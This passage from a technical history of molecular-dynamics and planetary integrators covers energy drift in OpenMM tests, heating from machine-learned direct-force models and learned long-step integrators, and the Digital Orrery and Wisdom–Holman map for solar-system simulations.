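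Test runs with OpenMM, another widely used simulation program, separate round-off from the integrator's error. They simulated ubiquitin (1,231 atoms) for 5 nanoseconds at constant energy, using leapfrog and no cut-off. With a 1 fs step, the energy typically changed by 2.2 kilojoules per mole from one picosecond to the next, while the fitted drift was only about 0.001 kilojoules per mole per picosecond. In double precision, halving the step to 0.5 fs and again to 0.25 fs made the changes 3.8 times smaller each time, close to the factor of 4 expected of a second-order method. In single precision, the second halving reduced them less and the drift became more noticeable, because round-off was by then a significant part of the error.

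A drift rate fitted to a single short run is unreliable. In runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 picoseconds, with ten runs at each length, the fitted rates varied by more than their average at every length. The energy also changed a lot from one picosecond to the next, but it did not follow an unlimited random walk. A walk with independent steps of that size would typically end about 160 kilojoules per mole from its start after 5 nanoseconds, at least ten times the actual net change. Most of the scatter is presumably Verlet's usual fluctuation around the modified Hamiltonian.

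Low drift is also weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because errors can offset each other. In further OpenMM runs, SHAKE held the bonds to hydrogen at fixed lengths. Loosening its tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ made the energy fall quickly. Lengthening the step from 2 to 2.6 fs as well, which alone would have heated the protein, removed most of the drift.

More generally, energy conservation is a limited test of a simulation's accuracy, because total energy is only one of thousands of quantities and the one that a symplectic method preserves best. In another OpenMM test, a variable-step integrator that is not symplectic followed a single elongated orbit more accurately than Verlet's method with the same number of steps, although the test was too short for either method to drift noticeably. A large, steady energy drift still shows that something is wrong, and it is a useful warning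 about the forces in particular, because a symplectic integrator does nothing to suppress drift that they cause.

### Models that predict forces directly

The most accurate forces come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are too slow for long simulations. Since the 2000s, chemists have trained models on the results of these calculations, and most of the recent models are neural networks. A model can compute the energy and differentiate it to obtain the forces, which ensures that the forces are a gradient even if the energy is inaccurate. It can also output the force on each atom directly, which avoids the differentiation but doesn't guarantee that the forces are a gradient.

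In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used nine models, two of which predicted forces directly, to simulate four small organic molecules, liquid water, a small peptide called alanine dipeptide and LiPS, a solid that conducts lithium ions. They recorded how long each simulation lasted before bond lengths or the spacing of atoms became impossible. The clearest comparison is between GemNet-T, which obtains forces by differentiating an energy, and GemNet-dT, a version of the same model that predicts them directly.

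| System | Length of run | Average time before collapse, GemNet-T | Average time before collapse, GemNet-dT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 300 ps | 72 ps | 192 ps |
| Ethanol | 300 ps | 169 ps | 300 ps |
| Naphthalene | 300 ps | 8 ps | 25 ps |
| Salicylic acid | 300 ps | 26 ps | 94 ps |
| Water | 500 ps | 25 ps | 7 ps |
| Alanine dipeptide | 5,000 ps | 5,000 ps | 0 ps |
| LiPS | 50 ps | 50 ps | 50 ps |

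Fu and colleagues took the peptide result as evidence that conserving energy makes simulations more stable. The results for the four organic molecules suggest the opposite, though the times varied widely between runs. Five other energy-conserving models also failed to complete any of their six runs on the peptide.

Collapse is a different fault from heating. It began when a few atoms moved into an arrangement unlike those in the training data, where the model predicted enormous forces, and it soon spread through the whole system. A model that computes forces by differentiating an energy can also collapse, because its energy function may have a deep minimum that the true energy lacks. Neither a smaller time step nor more training data prevented GemNet-T from collapsing on water. Accuracy on test data did not predict stability. GemNet-T had the smallest force error of all the models on water,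 while SphereNet, whose error was more than twenty times larger, ran for the full 500 picoseconds, though it got the diffusion rate badly wrong.

All the runs in the table used a thermostat, which can hide steady heating. When Fu and colleagues simulated LiPS without one, GemNet-T conserved energy and GemNet-dT did not. They suggested that forces like GemNet-dT's break time-reversal symmetry. The reversible swirl shows that this cannot be the explanation if the predicted forces depend only on positions.

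### How fast the water heated

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) measured the heating in *The dark side of the forces*. They trained two versions of a model called PET on the same data for liquid water, one that computes forces by differentiating an energy and one that predicts forces directly. They also tested a range of other models, including ORB-v2, a general-purpose direct-force model that led several materials benchmarks at the time.

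In a constant-energy simulation with direct PET, water warmed at about 7 kelvin per picosecond, more than ten thousand times the rate that GROMACS's default tolerance allows. With ORB it warmed about ten times faster. All the direct models heated the water, but none of the models that compute forces by differentiating an energy did. ORB and another direct model, Equiformer, also added energy rapidly in graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium.

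Bigi and colleagues measured how far each model's forces were from being a gradient by dividing the size of the antisymmetric part of the derivative matrix by the size of the whole matrix. This ratio was 0.004 for direct PET and 0.015 for ORB. For the spring with a swirl, it is about c/ω². If the atoms kept circling in the same direction, a ratio of 0.004 would add 2.5% to their energy on every circuit. The water's temperature took a whole picosecond to rise by about that much, presumably because its atoms keep changing direction, so most gains and losses cancel.

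They also moved a single water molecule through a closed series of rotations and distortions while holding the others fixed. The net work was zero for the models that differentiate an energy, 132 meV for direct PET (about five times kT at room temperature), and 15 meV for ORB. Yet ORB heated the liquid ten times faster than direct PET, so the work around one arbitrary loop is a poor predictor of heating.

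### What thermostats repaired

The same tests, run at a constant 300 kelvin, compare a Langevin thermostat, which acts on each atom separately, with a global thermostat, which rescales all the velocities together. Both act over a time τ. The table gives the temperature error in kelvin.

| Model | Thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct PET | Langevin, τ = 1,000 fs | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
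| Direct PET | Langevin, τ = 10 fs | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Direct PET | global, τ = 10 fs | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| ORB | Langevin, τ = 1,000 fs | +51 | +60 | +33 |
| ORB | Langevin, τ = 10 fs | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| ORB | global, τ = 10 fs | +1.0 | +36 | −70 |

A strong Langevin thermostat corrected all the temperatures but slowed diffusion about fivefold. The atoms then took longer to reach new arrangements, which cancelled the speed advantage of predicting forces directly. The global thermostat had little effect on the motion and kept the average temperature correct, but hydrogen and oxygen settled at different temperatures. Rescaling the velocities at every step to hold the total energy constant left a similar imbalance.

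A more elaborate thermostat had controlled integrator errors in water, but it failed here. With it, direct PET reached 524 kelvin and ORB 1,182. Bigi and colleagues attribute the failure to interactions between distant atoms. For pairs about 6 ångströms apart, the antisymmetric part of the derivative matrix was as large as the symmetric part. The slow, collective motions that depend on such pairs therefore receive the most spurious work relative to their true forces. The thermostat damps fast motions strongly but has little effect on these slow ones.

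Direct forces can also prevent a search for stable structures from converging. Such a search follows the forces downhill until they vanish, but forces that are not a gradient can drive it round a loop indefinitely. With strict convergence criteria, ORB succeeded for 9% of liquid water structures and 1% of a set of small organic molecules. MACE and SevenNet, two general-purpose models that differentiate an energy, succeeded for 83–88% of the water structures and 92–94% of the molecules. The two versions of PET were much closer to each other on liquid water, at 52% and 58%, so a direct model does not necessarily fail at this task.

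### Speed and the hybrid remedies

Speed was largely the motive for predicting forces directly, as it was for Verlet's choice in 1967, but this time the faster option was the one that causes heating. For 192 atoms of water, one step took 8.6 milliseconds with direct PET and 19.4 with the version that differentiates an energy. A direct model also needs two to four times less computation to train to its final accuracy. Large data sets strengthen the case for direct models, which can go through more data with the same computation and can learn from it to be nearly conservative. Bigi and colleagues expected this to make some of the faults less severe. Their direct PET had force errors about 30% larger than the energy-based version, and most of the general-purpose models they tested dated from 2023 and 2024, so the heating rates they measured do not necessarily apply to later models.

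Training a model explicitly to conserve energy is harder than training it to respect rotational symmetry. A network learns rotational symmetry from rotated copies of its training data, but no similar change to the data makes its forces the gradient of a potential. Directly penalizing the antisymmetric part of the derivative matrix of the forces would require up to 3N evaluations of the model for N atoms.

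They recommended hybrid models that can predict forces directly or get them by differentiating the energy. Training starts with direct forces and then switches to differentiating the energy, which reached the accuracy of an ordinary energy-based model in about a third of the time. During a simulation, the program uses the direct forces at every step and, as in r-RESPA, applies the difference between the two kinds of force as a slow kick every eight steps. On water, this was 18% slower than using direct forces alone, whereas differentiating at every step was 92% slower. The temperature stayed constant without a thermostat, and with the global thermostat, hydrogen and oxygen both stayed within 0.1 kelvin of the target.

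The usual guarantee for r-RESPA does not cover this scheme, because the fast forces and the slow corrections are a gradient only when added together. The evidence that the scheme works is therefore empirical, but the water heated again when the correction was applied every sixteen steps, which Bigi and colleagues attribute to resonance.

By 2025, PET-MAD, a general-purpose model from the same laboratory, could supply both kinds of forces. That year, Xiang Fu and other colleagues reported that accuracy on test data better predicted a model's usefulness among models that could conserve energy in a simulation than among those that could not.

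### Learned steps of 16 femtoseconds and more

A network can also replace the integrator. It predicts the positions and momenta of all the atoms many ordinary time steps ahead from their current values, without computing any forces. Bigi, Kristiadi and colleagues (2025), in *FlashMD*, trained such networks on short Verlet simulations that used PET-MAD's forces. One general-purpose version simulated alanine dipeptide in water with steps of 16 fs, 32 times the longest step that was safe with Verlet's method, and reproduced the main features of the molecule's shapes. Another simulated an aluminium surface in steps of 64 fs.

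These learned steps are not constrained to be symplectic, and constant-energy simulations that use them drift badly unless the program rescales the momenta after each step. Even with rescaling, when the general-purpose network simulated water in 1 fs steps with a global thermostat, the oxygen was 59 kelvin too cold and the hydrogen 28 kelvin too hot. With 16 fs steps, the oxygen was only 9 kelvin too hot and the hydrogen 4 kelvin too cold, so the length of the step was evidently not the main problem. A network that takes shorter steps makes more predictions over a given time, and each prediction adds error.

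Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti (2025), in *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics*, built a symplectic successor. Their network outputs a single number S, which depends on the averages q̄ and p̄ of the old and new positions and momenta. The slopes of S give the step:

new q − old q = ∂S/∂p̄,  new p − old p = −∂S/∂q̄

Any smooth S defines a symplectic step in this way, so the step is symplectic even if the network is inaccurate. If S does not change when p̄ changes sign, the step is also time-reversible.

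Choosing S = hH, where H is the Hamiltonian, gives the implicit midpoint rule. For an oscillator, the exact choice is

S = (2/ω) tan(ωh/2) H

With ω = 1 and h = 0.5, the factor in front of H is 0.5107 instead of 0.5, which removes the 2% frequency error of the midpoint rule. The formula fails at ωh = π, where the tangent becomes infinite. For a bond that vibrates once every 10 fs, that happens at a step of 5 fs, the same length at which r-RESPA first resonates. *Symplecticity-Preserving Prediction of Hamiltonian Dynamics by Generalized Kernel Interpolation* (2026) instead uses the old positions and new momenta as variables, and proves that a suitable S exists if the step is short enough. For the oscillator, that version fails sooner, at a step of a quarter of a period.

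The new positions and momenta appear on both sides of the equations, so the program has to solve the equations by repeated approximation. Bigi and colleagues start from the prediction of a direct network like FlashMD and improve it in rounds. In water at 300 kelvin with 2 fs steps, the direct prediction drifted and gave hydrogen and oxygen different temperatures, and each additional round reduced both faults. For germanium telluride, a material used in computer memory, sixteen rounds were enough to equalize the temperatures of the two elements with 30 fs steps. In liquid argon at constant energy with 16 fs steps, the direct network heated the liquid rapidly, while the symplectic one conserved energy very well.

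The theory behind these results is less secure than for Verlet's method. Bigi and colleagues argue that a modified Hamiltonian exists if the trained network varies smoothly with h, but they assume this smoothness, and each network learns only one step length. The steps are also long compared with the fastest vibrations, and r-RESPA's resonances show that a symplectic method can still gain energy without limit under those conditions. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds also makes each step only approximately symplectic.

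The extra rounds also use up part of the time saved. A 100-picosecond run of solid aluminium took 0.23 hours with the symplectic network, six times faster than the 1.39 hours it took with a conventional integrator and PET-MAD's forces. The network gave no speedup for argon and water with simple force formulas, because those formulas take far less computation to evaluate than a network does.

These networks learn from trajectories, which someone first has to compute with small steps. Ripken, Plainer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps*, avoid this by training on separate snapshots of molecules and their forces. Their network predicts the average velocity and average force over a step of any length up to a chosen maximum. For a step of zero length, these must equal the present velocity v and force f. For longer steps, the training uses a condition that the true averages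 ū satisfy:

ū = (v, f) + Δt × dū/dt

Here Δt is the length of the step, and the derivative describes how the average changes as the starting point moves along the trajectory while the end point stays fixed. The chain rule gives this derivative from v and f alone, so training doesn't require simulating the motion. Training takes about 30% longer than for an ordinary force model, and the resulting network ran stably with steps far beyond the usual limit. The exact solution of the condition would be symplectic, but an imperfect network need not be. Even at zero step length, the network predicts its forces directly.

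## The outer planets, 1986 to 1992: from the Digital Orrery to the Wisdom–Holman map

Astronomers know the forces between planets much better than chemists know those between atoms. Gravity has a smooth potential energy, and with only a handful of bodies a program can include every pair, so it needs no cut-offs or neighbour lists. Almost all the energy error in such a simulation therefore comes from the integrator or from round-off. But the integrator has to meet a stricter standard than in simulations of liquids, because chemists mostly want averages, whereas astronomers testing whether the solar system is stable have to follow the same few bodies for tens of millions of orbits.

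### How an energy error moves a planet

A planet's energy determines its period. The energy is proportional to −1/a, where a is half the long axis of the orbit, and by Kepler's third law the average angular speed n is proportional to a^(−3/2). A small relative error δ in the energy therefore changes n by a fraction 3δ/2. If the relative energy error grows steadily as αt, the error in the planet's longitude (its angle around the Sun) is

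(3/4) n α t²

If the energy error is bounded, the planet's average energy may still be off by a small, constant amount, so its longitude error grows only in proportion to time.

Round-off error grows at a rate between these two. If the rounding errors are as often positive as negative, N of them add up to about √N times a typical one. The energy error then grows as the square root of time and the longitude error as t^(3/2). Astronomers call this Brouwer's law, after Dirk Brouwer, who published it in 1937. Rein and Tamayo (2015) describe it in *WHFast* as the best behaviour a program can achieve without storing more digits or doing fewer operations. With a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ per step, a billion steps produce an error of about three parts in 10¹² if the signs are random, but one part in 10⁷ if the signs are all the same.

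### The Digital Orrery

An orrery is a mechanical model of the solar system. *A Digital Orrery* (Applegate, Douglas and colleagues, 1985) describes an electronic one, a computer designed only to follow small numbers of bodies on nearly circular orbits. It had ten identical circuit boards connected in a ring, one for each body. The boards all carried out the same instruction at once, and each passed a body's position and mass to its neighbour until they had covered every pair of bodies. The machine took up about a cubic foot and drew 150 watts. With six of its boards, it followed the outer planets for 40,000 years in about 100 seconds. A VAX-11/780, a common minicomputer of the time, needed about an hour.

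Its integrator was a multistep method of the kind Störmer had used:

xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + h²(c₀aₙ + c₁aₙ₋₁ + … + cₘaₙ₋ₘ)

With c₀ = 1 and the other coefficients zero, this is Verlet's two-step rule. The accelerations from earlier steps raise the order to 12 and still require only one force evaluation per step, but they make the method asymmetric in time, as they do in Gear's method.

Like Verlet's two-step form, it is also sensitive to round-off. The Orrery's arithmetic chips held 55 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits, which was too few, so the program had to carry out a few critical operations at higher precision in software. These took about 20% of the running time. Applegate and colleagues list the insufficient precision among their design mistakes and admit they could have foreseen it.

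Applegate, Douglas and colleagues (1986), in *The Outer Solar System for 200 Million Years*, used the Orrery to follow the five outer planets for 100 million years forwards and 100 million backwards. Until then the longest runs had covered a few million years. The time step was about 40 days, and the relative energy error grew by 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year. Even at that rate, the formula above gives a longitude error of 41 degrees for Jupiter after 100 million years. If all the energy error is in Jupiter's orbit, which holds about 84% of the planets' orbital energy, the longitude error is 49 degrees.

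### A specially chosen time step

Sussman and Wisdom (1988), in *Numerical Evidence that the Motion of Pluto is Chaotic*, gave the error as about 50 degrees and said it had limited the earlier runs to 100 million years in each direction. For a longer run, they kept the same integrator but looked for a better step size. The energy error always grew almost in proportion to time, but the rate depended on the step size in a complicated way, positive for some sizes and negative for others. The numerical analyst William Kahan suggested that the rate might be zero at some step sizes in between. After a dozen trial runs of 3 million years each and many shorter ones, Sussman and Wisdom chose a step size of 32.7 days.

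For a 12th-order method, shortening the step from 40 to 32.7 days should reduce the error about elevenfold, but the energy drift fell by a factor of 600, to 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ per year. Sussman and Wisdom quote much higher rates for other long runs: 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the million-year run by Cohen, Hubbard and Oesterwinter in 1973, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a 6-million-year run by Kinoshita and Nakai, and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for LONGSTOP, a project by Archie Roy, Andrea Milani, Anna Nobili and others that later reached 50 million years in each direction.

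Letting errors cancel can lower the drift without making the computed path accurate, as the OpenMM protein runs with a loosened SHAKE tolerance showed. Sussman and Wisdom therefore checked accuracy by integrating the planets' orbits forwards for 3 million years and then back again. Each planet returned to within about 1,500 kilometres of its starting point. This test is more informative for a Störmer method than for leapfrog, because leapfrog retraces its path even when the path is wrong. Sussman and Wisdom estimated that the error in Jupiter's longitude was about 4 minutes of arc after 100 million years and about 5 degrees after 845 million.

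The long run showed that Pluto's motion is chaotic. Sussman and Wisdom followed several massless Plutos from slightly different starting points. The separations between them grew exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20 million years, whereas in regular motion they would have grown roughly in proportion to time. Pluto's orbit had appeared stable in the 1986 run, but that run had only ruled out growth by a factor of e in less than about 6 million years, so the two results are compatible.

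Round-off error nearly spoiled the measurement. At first the separations grew as t^(3/2), as Brouwer's law predicts for position errors, and they grew exactly as fast when the Plutos orbited the Sun without other planets. The relative growth rate of t^(3/2) is 3/(2t), which falls to one part in 20 million per year only after 30 million years. But during the first half of the run, the program had reset the separations to a small value every 275,000 years, so it measured mostly round-off and its estimate of the exponential rate was about four times too high. Sussman and Wisdom discarded that half and checked the rest with a second method, which computes the growth of an infinitely small separation.

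### Kepler orbits and kicks

All these runs recomputed the Sun's pull at every step, although that pull alone would produce an ellipse that astronomers have known how to calculate since Newton. Wisdom and Holman (1991), in *Symplectic maps for the n-body problem*, removed this work by dividing the Hamiltonian into two parts:

H = H_Kepler + H_Interaction

The division is cleanest in Jacobi coordinates, which give each planet's position relative to the centre of mass of the Sun and all the planets inside its orbit. In these coordinates the kinetic energy is a sum of separate terms, one for each planet. H_Kepler then consists of one independent two-body problem per planet,

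p²/2m − GmM/r

where r is the planet's distance from that centre of mass, M is the total mass of the Sun and the planets out to and including this one, and m is very nearly the planet's own mass. H_Interaction is whatever remains, namely the planets' mutual pulls and small corrections to the Sun's. It depends only on positions and is smaller than H_Kepler by roughly the ratio of a planet's mass to the Sun's, which is about 0.001 for Jupiter.

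One step of the Wisdom–Holman map goes as follows:

1. Move each planet along its two-body orbit for half a step, h/2.
2. Compute the interaction forces at the new positions and change every velocity by h times the resulting acceleration.
3. Move each planet along its new two-body orbit for another half step.

Each move is the exact motion for one part of the Hamiltonian, so the map is symplectic. Like Verlet's method, it is also time-reversible. In a long run, the half move that ends one step merges with the half move that begins the next, so a full step needs one orbital move per planet and one computation of the planets' mutual pulls.

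The orbital move has to be fast. Wisdom, in *Long Term Evolution of the Solar System* (1992), explains that the traditional description of an orbit by its size, shape and orientation would have required cumbersome conversions before and after each kick. The map avoids them with two functions due to Gauss. A planet on a two-body orbit stays in the plane of its starting position x and velocity v, so after a time t its position must be a combination of the two:

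x(t) = f x + g v,  v(t) = f' x + g' v

f = 1 − (a/r)(1 − cos s),  g = t − (s − sin s)/n

Here r is the starting distance, f' and g' are the time derivatives of f and g, and s is an angle that measures progress around the ellipse. It follows from a version of Kepler's equation,

nt = s − (1 − r/a) sin s + (x·v/na²)(1 − cos s)

which has no closed solution, so the program solves it by repeated approximation. On a circular orbit s is simply nt, f is cos nt and g is (sin nt)/n.

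Jupiter moves about 30 degrees around the Sun in a year. If it moved in a straight line for that year, as in one of Verlet's drifts, it would end up 13% too far from the Sun. The map's drift follows the curved orbit exactly. A single planet therefore stays on the right ellipse whatever the step size, and the ellipse's long axis doesn't falsely rotate as it does in Verlet's method.

Grubmuller and colleagues found this construction for proteins in the same year, and it became r-RESPA. The Sun's pull acts as the fast forces, and the pulls of the other planets are the slow kicks. In a molecule, though, the fast motion has no exact solution, so the program must take many small inner steps.

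The oscillator with a strong and a weak spring shows how the error depends on the size of the kicks. If the weak spring is ε times as stiff as the strong one and θ = ωh is small, the map's energy fluctuates by a fraction of about εθ²/6, and its frequency is too high by a fraction of about ε²θ²/24. For Verlet's method, which treats both springs as kicks, the corresponding errors are θ²/4 and θ²/24. With ε = 0.001 and a step in which the oscillator turns through 30 degrees, the energy fluctuates by 7% in Verlet's method and by 0.005% in the map. Verlet's method gets a full cycle ahead after about 83 periods, while the map takes about 84 million.

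The oscillator example makes the map's timing look more accurate than it generally is for planets. A planet's period, unlike an oscillator's, depends on its energy, so a fluctuation in energy can shift the average period. For planets, the errors in both energy and timing are generally proportional to ε unless the program corrects the starting values.

### Why Wisdom expected it to work

Wisdom derived the map from the idea of averaging, not from the theory of symplectic integration. In 1982 he had studied asteroids whose periods are close to a third of Jupiter's. Astronomers normally simplify such problems by averaging, which means dropping from the Hamiltonian every term that oscillates at least once per orbit, because the effects of these terms largely cancel. Wisdom reasoned that if such terms could be dropped safely, similar ones could be added safely. He chose additions that turned the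 remaining forces into periodic kicks.

A train of kicks, one every time h, is equivalent to a steady force plus rapid oscillations:

1 + 2 cos(2πt/h) + 2 cos(4πt/h) + …

Multiplying H_Interaction by this series gives the Hamiltonian of the map. The first term is the true interaction, and the others average out if they oscillate quickly compared with the changes the astronomer is studying. The 1982 method worked only near a chosen resonance and for orbits not too elongated or tilted, because it relied on a long algebraic expansion of the forces. The 1991 map skips the averaging and keeps the full forces, adding only the fast terms.

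Wisdom (2018) defends this account of the map's origin in *The dynamical systems approach to numerical integration*. Papers including one by Prasenjit Saha and Scott Tremaine in 1992 had presented the map as an application of the general theory of splitting a Hamiltonian, but he writes that being symplectic "was never the motivating property". He learned only after publishing his 1982 method that it was symplectic. By 1987 he was showing audiences an integrator of the same kind for the Hénon–Heiles model, but he never published it.

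He also argues that the kicked Hamiltonian describes the map better than a modified Hamiltonian does, because the kicked Hamiltonian is exact, while the series for the modified one generally diverges. His example is a pendulum integrated with the simplest symplectic method. The computed motion can be chaotic, which would be impossible if it stayed on the contours of a conserved function. The kicked Hamiltonian shows where the time step can cause trouble, but because it changes with time, it doesn't directly explain why the energy stays steady. The modified Hamiltonian does explain this, as long as the step is small enough for it to be nearly conserved.

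The added oscillations cause trouble when they are in step with the planets, because their effects then no longer average out. *Symplectic Maps for the n-Body Problem* (1992), a sequel to the 1991 paper, found that the map's main instability arises where these step-size resonances overlap. It also noted that a step-size resonance could overlap with a real one and create chaos absent from the actual system. This risk was serious because the method's first major use was to look for chaos.

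Hiroshi Kinoshita, Haruo Yoshida and Hiroshi Nakai independently developed the same kind of map in 1991, and they did start from symplectic integration. In *New Methods for Long-Time Numerical Integration of Planetary Orbits* (1992), Kinoshita and Nakai note that a method designed for energy split into kinetic and potential parts works equally well if the first part produces any solvable motion and the second depends only on positions. For planets, that motion is the two-body orbit.

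### A billion years in under two weeks

Wisdom and Holman first compared the map with conventional integrators on simplified problems with two large bodies and a massless third one. The results agreed well, even for elongated orbits. They then used the map to follow the outer planets for a billion years with a step of about one year, eleven times as long as the Orrery's.

According to Wisdom, the run took less than two weeks on an ordinary Hewlett-Packard workstation. The Orrery had needed about three months for 845 million years, but the machines differed, so these times are only a rough guide to the methods' relative speed. At the speed Applegate and colleagues measured in 1985, the Orrery would have covered 845 million years in about 24 days, and some of the remaining time was presumably spent computing the extra Plutos. The difference in step size better supports Wisdom's claim that the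 map is typically about ten times faster than other methods.

Despite its long time step, the map reproduced the slow changes that the Orrery had found, including a 137-million-year variation in the shape and orientation of Pluto's orbit. The distance between simulated Plutos that started close together grew by a factor of e every 15 to 20 million years, consistent with the earlier figure. The new run used a different method, a very different time step that nobody had specially selected, and a computer with different numerical precision, so an integrator error could hardly have produced the same chaos in both runs.

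The agreement doesn't show how well either model represented the real Pluto. Both runs left out the inner planets, and critics had pointed out that the Orrery's value for Neptune's mass was out of date. Wisdom answered that later runs with other masses and starting positions gave a similar rate of separation. *A study of symplectic integrators for planetary system problems* (Hernandez and Dehnen, 2016) repeated the calculation over 500 million years with a newer map and found that different starting conditions changed some of Pluto's behaviour.

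### The whole solar system for 100 million years

Including the inner planets makes the problem much harder, because Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days and needs a short time step. In 1991 the longest direct simulation of all the planets, by Thomas Quinn, Scott Tremaine and Martin Duncan, covered 3 million years. Jacques Laskar had covered far longer times in 1989 by integrating averaged equations with more than 100,000 terms, and had found that the solar system is chaotic. But averaging and truncating a series can make regular motion chaotic, so his result needed a direct test.

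Sussman and Wisdom used the map to follow all the planets for nearly 100 million years. They ran eight such simulations side by side on the Supercomputer Toolkit, a successor to the Orrery about 20 times as fast, in about 1,000 hours. They copied the starting conditions and physical model of Quinn and colleagues, including the effects of general relativity, so that they could compare the first 3 million years directly. Their step was about ten times as long. Wisdom gives the largest differences in eccentricity over that period:

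| Planet | Laskar against Quinn and colleagues | Map against Quinn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.0041 | 0.000018 |
| Earth | 0.0024 | 0.000059 |
| Mars | 0.0041 | 0.000132 |
| Jupiter | 0.0038 | 0.000047 |
| Saturn | 0.0081 | 0.000162 |

The direction of Mercury's nearest point to the Sun differed by only about 0.0001 radians, although general relativity alone turns it through a full circle in that time. The larger differences in Laskar's column may come from his physical model rather than from averaging.

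The comparison covers only 3% of the run, but extending it would soon have become meaningless. If nearby solutions separate by a factor of e every 5 million years, a small difference grows about half a billion times in 100 million years. Two methods can still agree on the rate of separation, and these two did. Laskar had found that the separation grows by a factor of e every 5 million years, and Sussman and Wisdom's *Chaotic evolution of the solar system* (1992) gives about 4 million.

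The results for the giant planets alone were less clear. They too appeared chaotic, but small variations in the model could make their motion regular, and the rate at which nearby solutions separated depended on the time step. *The Origin of Chaos in the Outer Solar System* later traced the chaos to a resonance involving Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus together. The bands of orbital sizes that produce it are only about three parts in a million wide, so a tiny change in the orbits can move the planets out of them. The resonance is real, but an error too small to matter for most other purposes could determine whether a given run showed it.

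### Speed or drift

The record contains complaints about energy drift in simulations of planets, but not of argon. Sussman and Wisdom reported that drift had restricted the first long Orrery runs. Kinoshita and Nakai called the steady growth of errors in energy and angular momentum the most serious problem with conventional integrators, and thought that because fast computers had become cheap, "the computer time is now a minor problem". They gave drift as their reason for turning to symplectic methods.

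Wisdom found the computation time of the Wisdom–Holman map "most astounding." Reducing drift was not the main reason for the map. By 1988 the specially chosen step had already reduced drift so much that Wisdom still called the Orrery's run the most accurate integration by any measure, even after the map existed.

The map was much less accurate in energy than the Orrery's integration. Rein and Tamayo report a bounded relative energy error of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for such a map on the outer planets with a step of 1.5 days. The error is proportional to the square of the step, so a one-year step should give about 2 × 10⁻⁶, several thousand times the error that the Orrery accumulated in 845 million years. An average energy error of half that size could put Jupiter more than a hundred revolutions out of position after a billion years, compared with the Orrery's estimated 5 degrees. As Wisdom's averaging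 argument had predicted, this hardly mattered for the slow changes in the orbits' shapes and tilts, which depend little on where each planet is at a given moment.

Kinoshita and Nakai compared two methods by following the five outer planets for 500,000 years with 50-day steps. One was a sixth-order symplectic method that splits the energy into kinetic and potential parts, and the other was a Störmer method that they describe as the one used on the Orrery. The symplectic method's energy showed no trend, while the Störmer method's drifted steadily. But the symplectic method needed seven force evaluations per step and took about five times as long. Methods of this sort did not replace Störmer's. The Wisdom–Holman map, which was both drift-free and fast, became the standard.

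Still, the two motives are hard to separate completely. A one-year step saves time only if its large error does not accumulate. If the energy drifted by even one part in 10¹² per step, it would be off by 0.1% after a billion years, and Jupiter's longitude would be off by tens of thousands of revolutions. The absence of drift made the long step usable, much as it let chemists take longer steps with Verlet's method than with Gear's.

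### Multistep methods without drift

Time-reversible methods offered another way to avoid drift, besides symplectic ones. In 1990 Gerald Quinlan and Scott Tremaine constructed multistep methods that are time-reversible because their coefficients read the same forwards and backwards. Verlet's two-step rule is the simplest member of this family, and the higher-order members still need only one force evaluation per step.

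Quinlan and Tremaine had found by experiment that the longitude error of these symmetric methods grows only in proportion to time. Kinoshita and Nakai proved it for a two-body orbit. Because of the symmetry, the error at each step depends only on even time derivatives of the position, which are the same on the way out from the Sun as on the way back in. The planet therefore loses on one half of the orbit any energy it falsely gains on the other. Kinoshita and Nakai confirmed this with a 12th-order method over 100,000 revolutions, using a step that corresponds to 40 days for Jupiter. When they simulated the five outer planets for 10,000 years, Jupiter's longitude error grew in proportion to time with the symmetric method and to time squared with the Störmer method.

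On this evidence the symmetric methods were better than the sixth-order symplectic one, since they were equally free of drift and much faster. The next year, however, Quinlan and Alar Toomre found that the symmetric methods become unstable at certain step sizes. A multistep rule has extra solutions that do not correspond to any real motion, and these can resonate with the orbit. With one such method the error grew exponentially at 60, 90, 120 and 150 steps per orbit. A user can easily avoid those values for a single planet, but each additional planet adds more step sizes to avoid.

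Ordinary Störmer methods also remained in use. *Successive Refinements in Long-Term Integrations of Planetary Orbits* optimized one to reduce round-off. The resulting orbits agreed well with earlier studies for the past 5 million years but not for earlier times. Because the system is chaotic, this disagreement does not show which calculation is better.

In 1991, Brett Gladman, Martin Duncan and Jeff Candy studied symplectic methods for planets, including a fourth-order method that treats kinetic and potential energy separately. Rein and Tamayo later compared that method with several Wisdom–Holman programs by simulating the four giant planets for 1,000 Jupiter orbits. The fourth-order method did well with very short steps but poorly with long ones, because it needs many steps per orbit just to follow the planets around the Sun.

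### Symplectic correctors

Much of the map's apparent error comes from treating its variables as the real positions and velocities. The kicks make the computed values wobble slightly around those of a smoother motion. Wisdom and William Tittemore met this problem in the 1980s while studying the moons of Uranus, and worked out how to convert the map's variables to real ones. In 1996 Wisdom, Holman and Jihad Touma turned the conversion into a general method, the symplectic corrector.

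A corrector is a short sequence of orbital moves and kicks, some of them backwards in time. The program applies it once before the first step, to convert the real starting values to the map's variables, and applies its inverse whenever the user wants output. The steps in between are unchanged, so the corrector adds negligible computing time. With ε again the ratio of the planets' masses to the Sun's, it reduces the energy error from about εh² to about εhᴷ + ε²h², where K is the order of the corrector.

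For planets as massive as Jupiter, this is about a thousandfold improvement. Wisdom reports that applying a corrector to the stored data from the 100-million-year run, several years after it had finished, reduced the apparent errors by about that much. Toxvaerd and colleagues did something similar for a simulated liquid when they added the first correction to Verlet's energy. Correcting the starting values also gives each planet very nearly the right average energy, and hence the right period, so its longitude error grows much more slowly.

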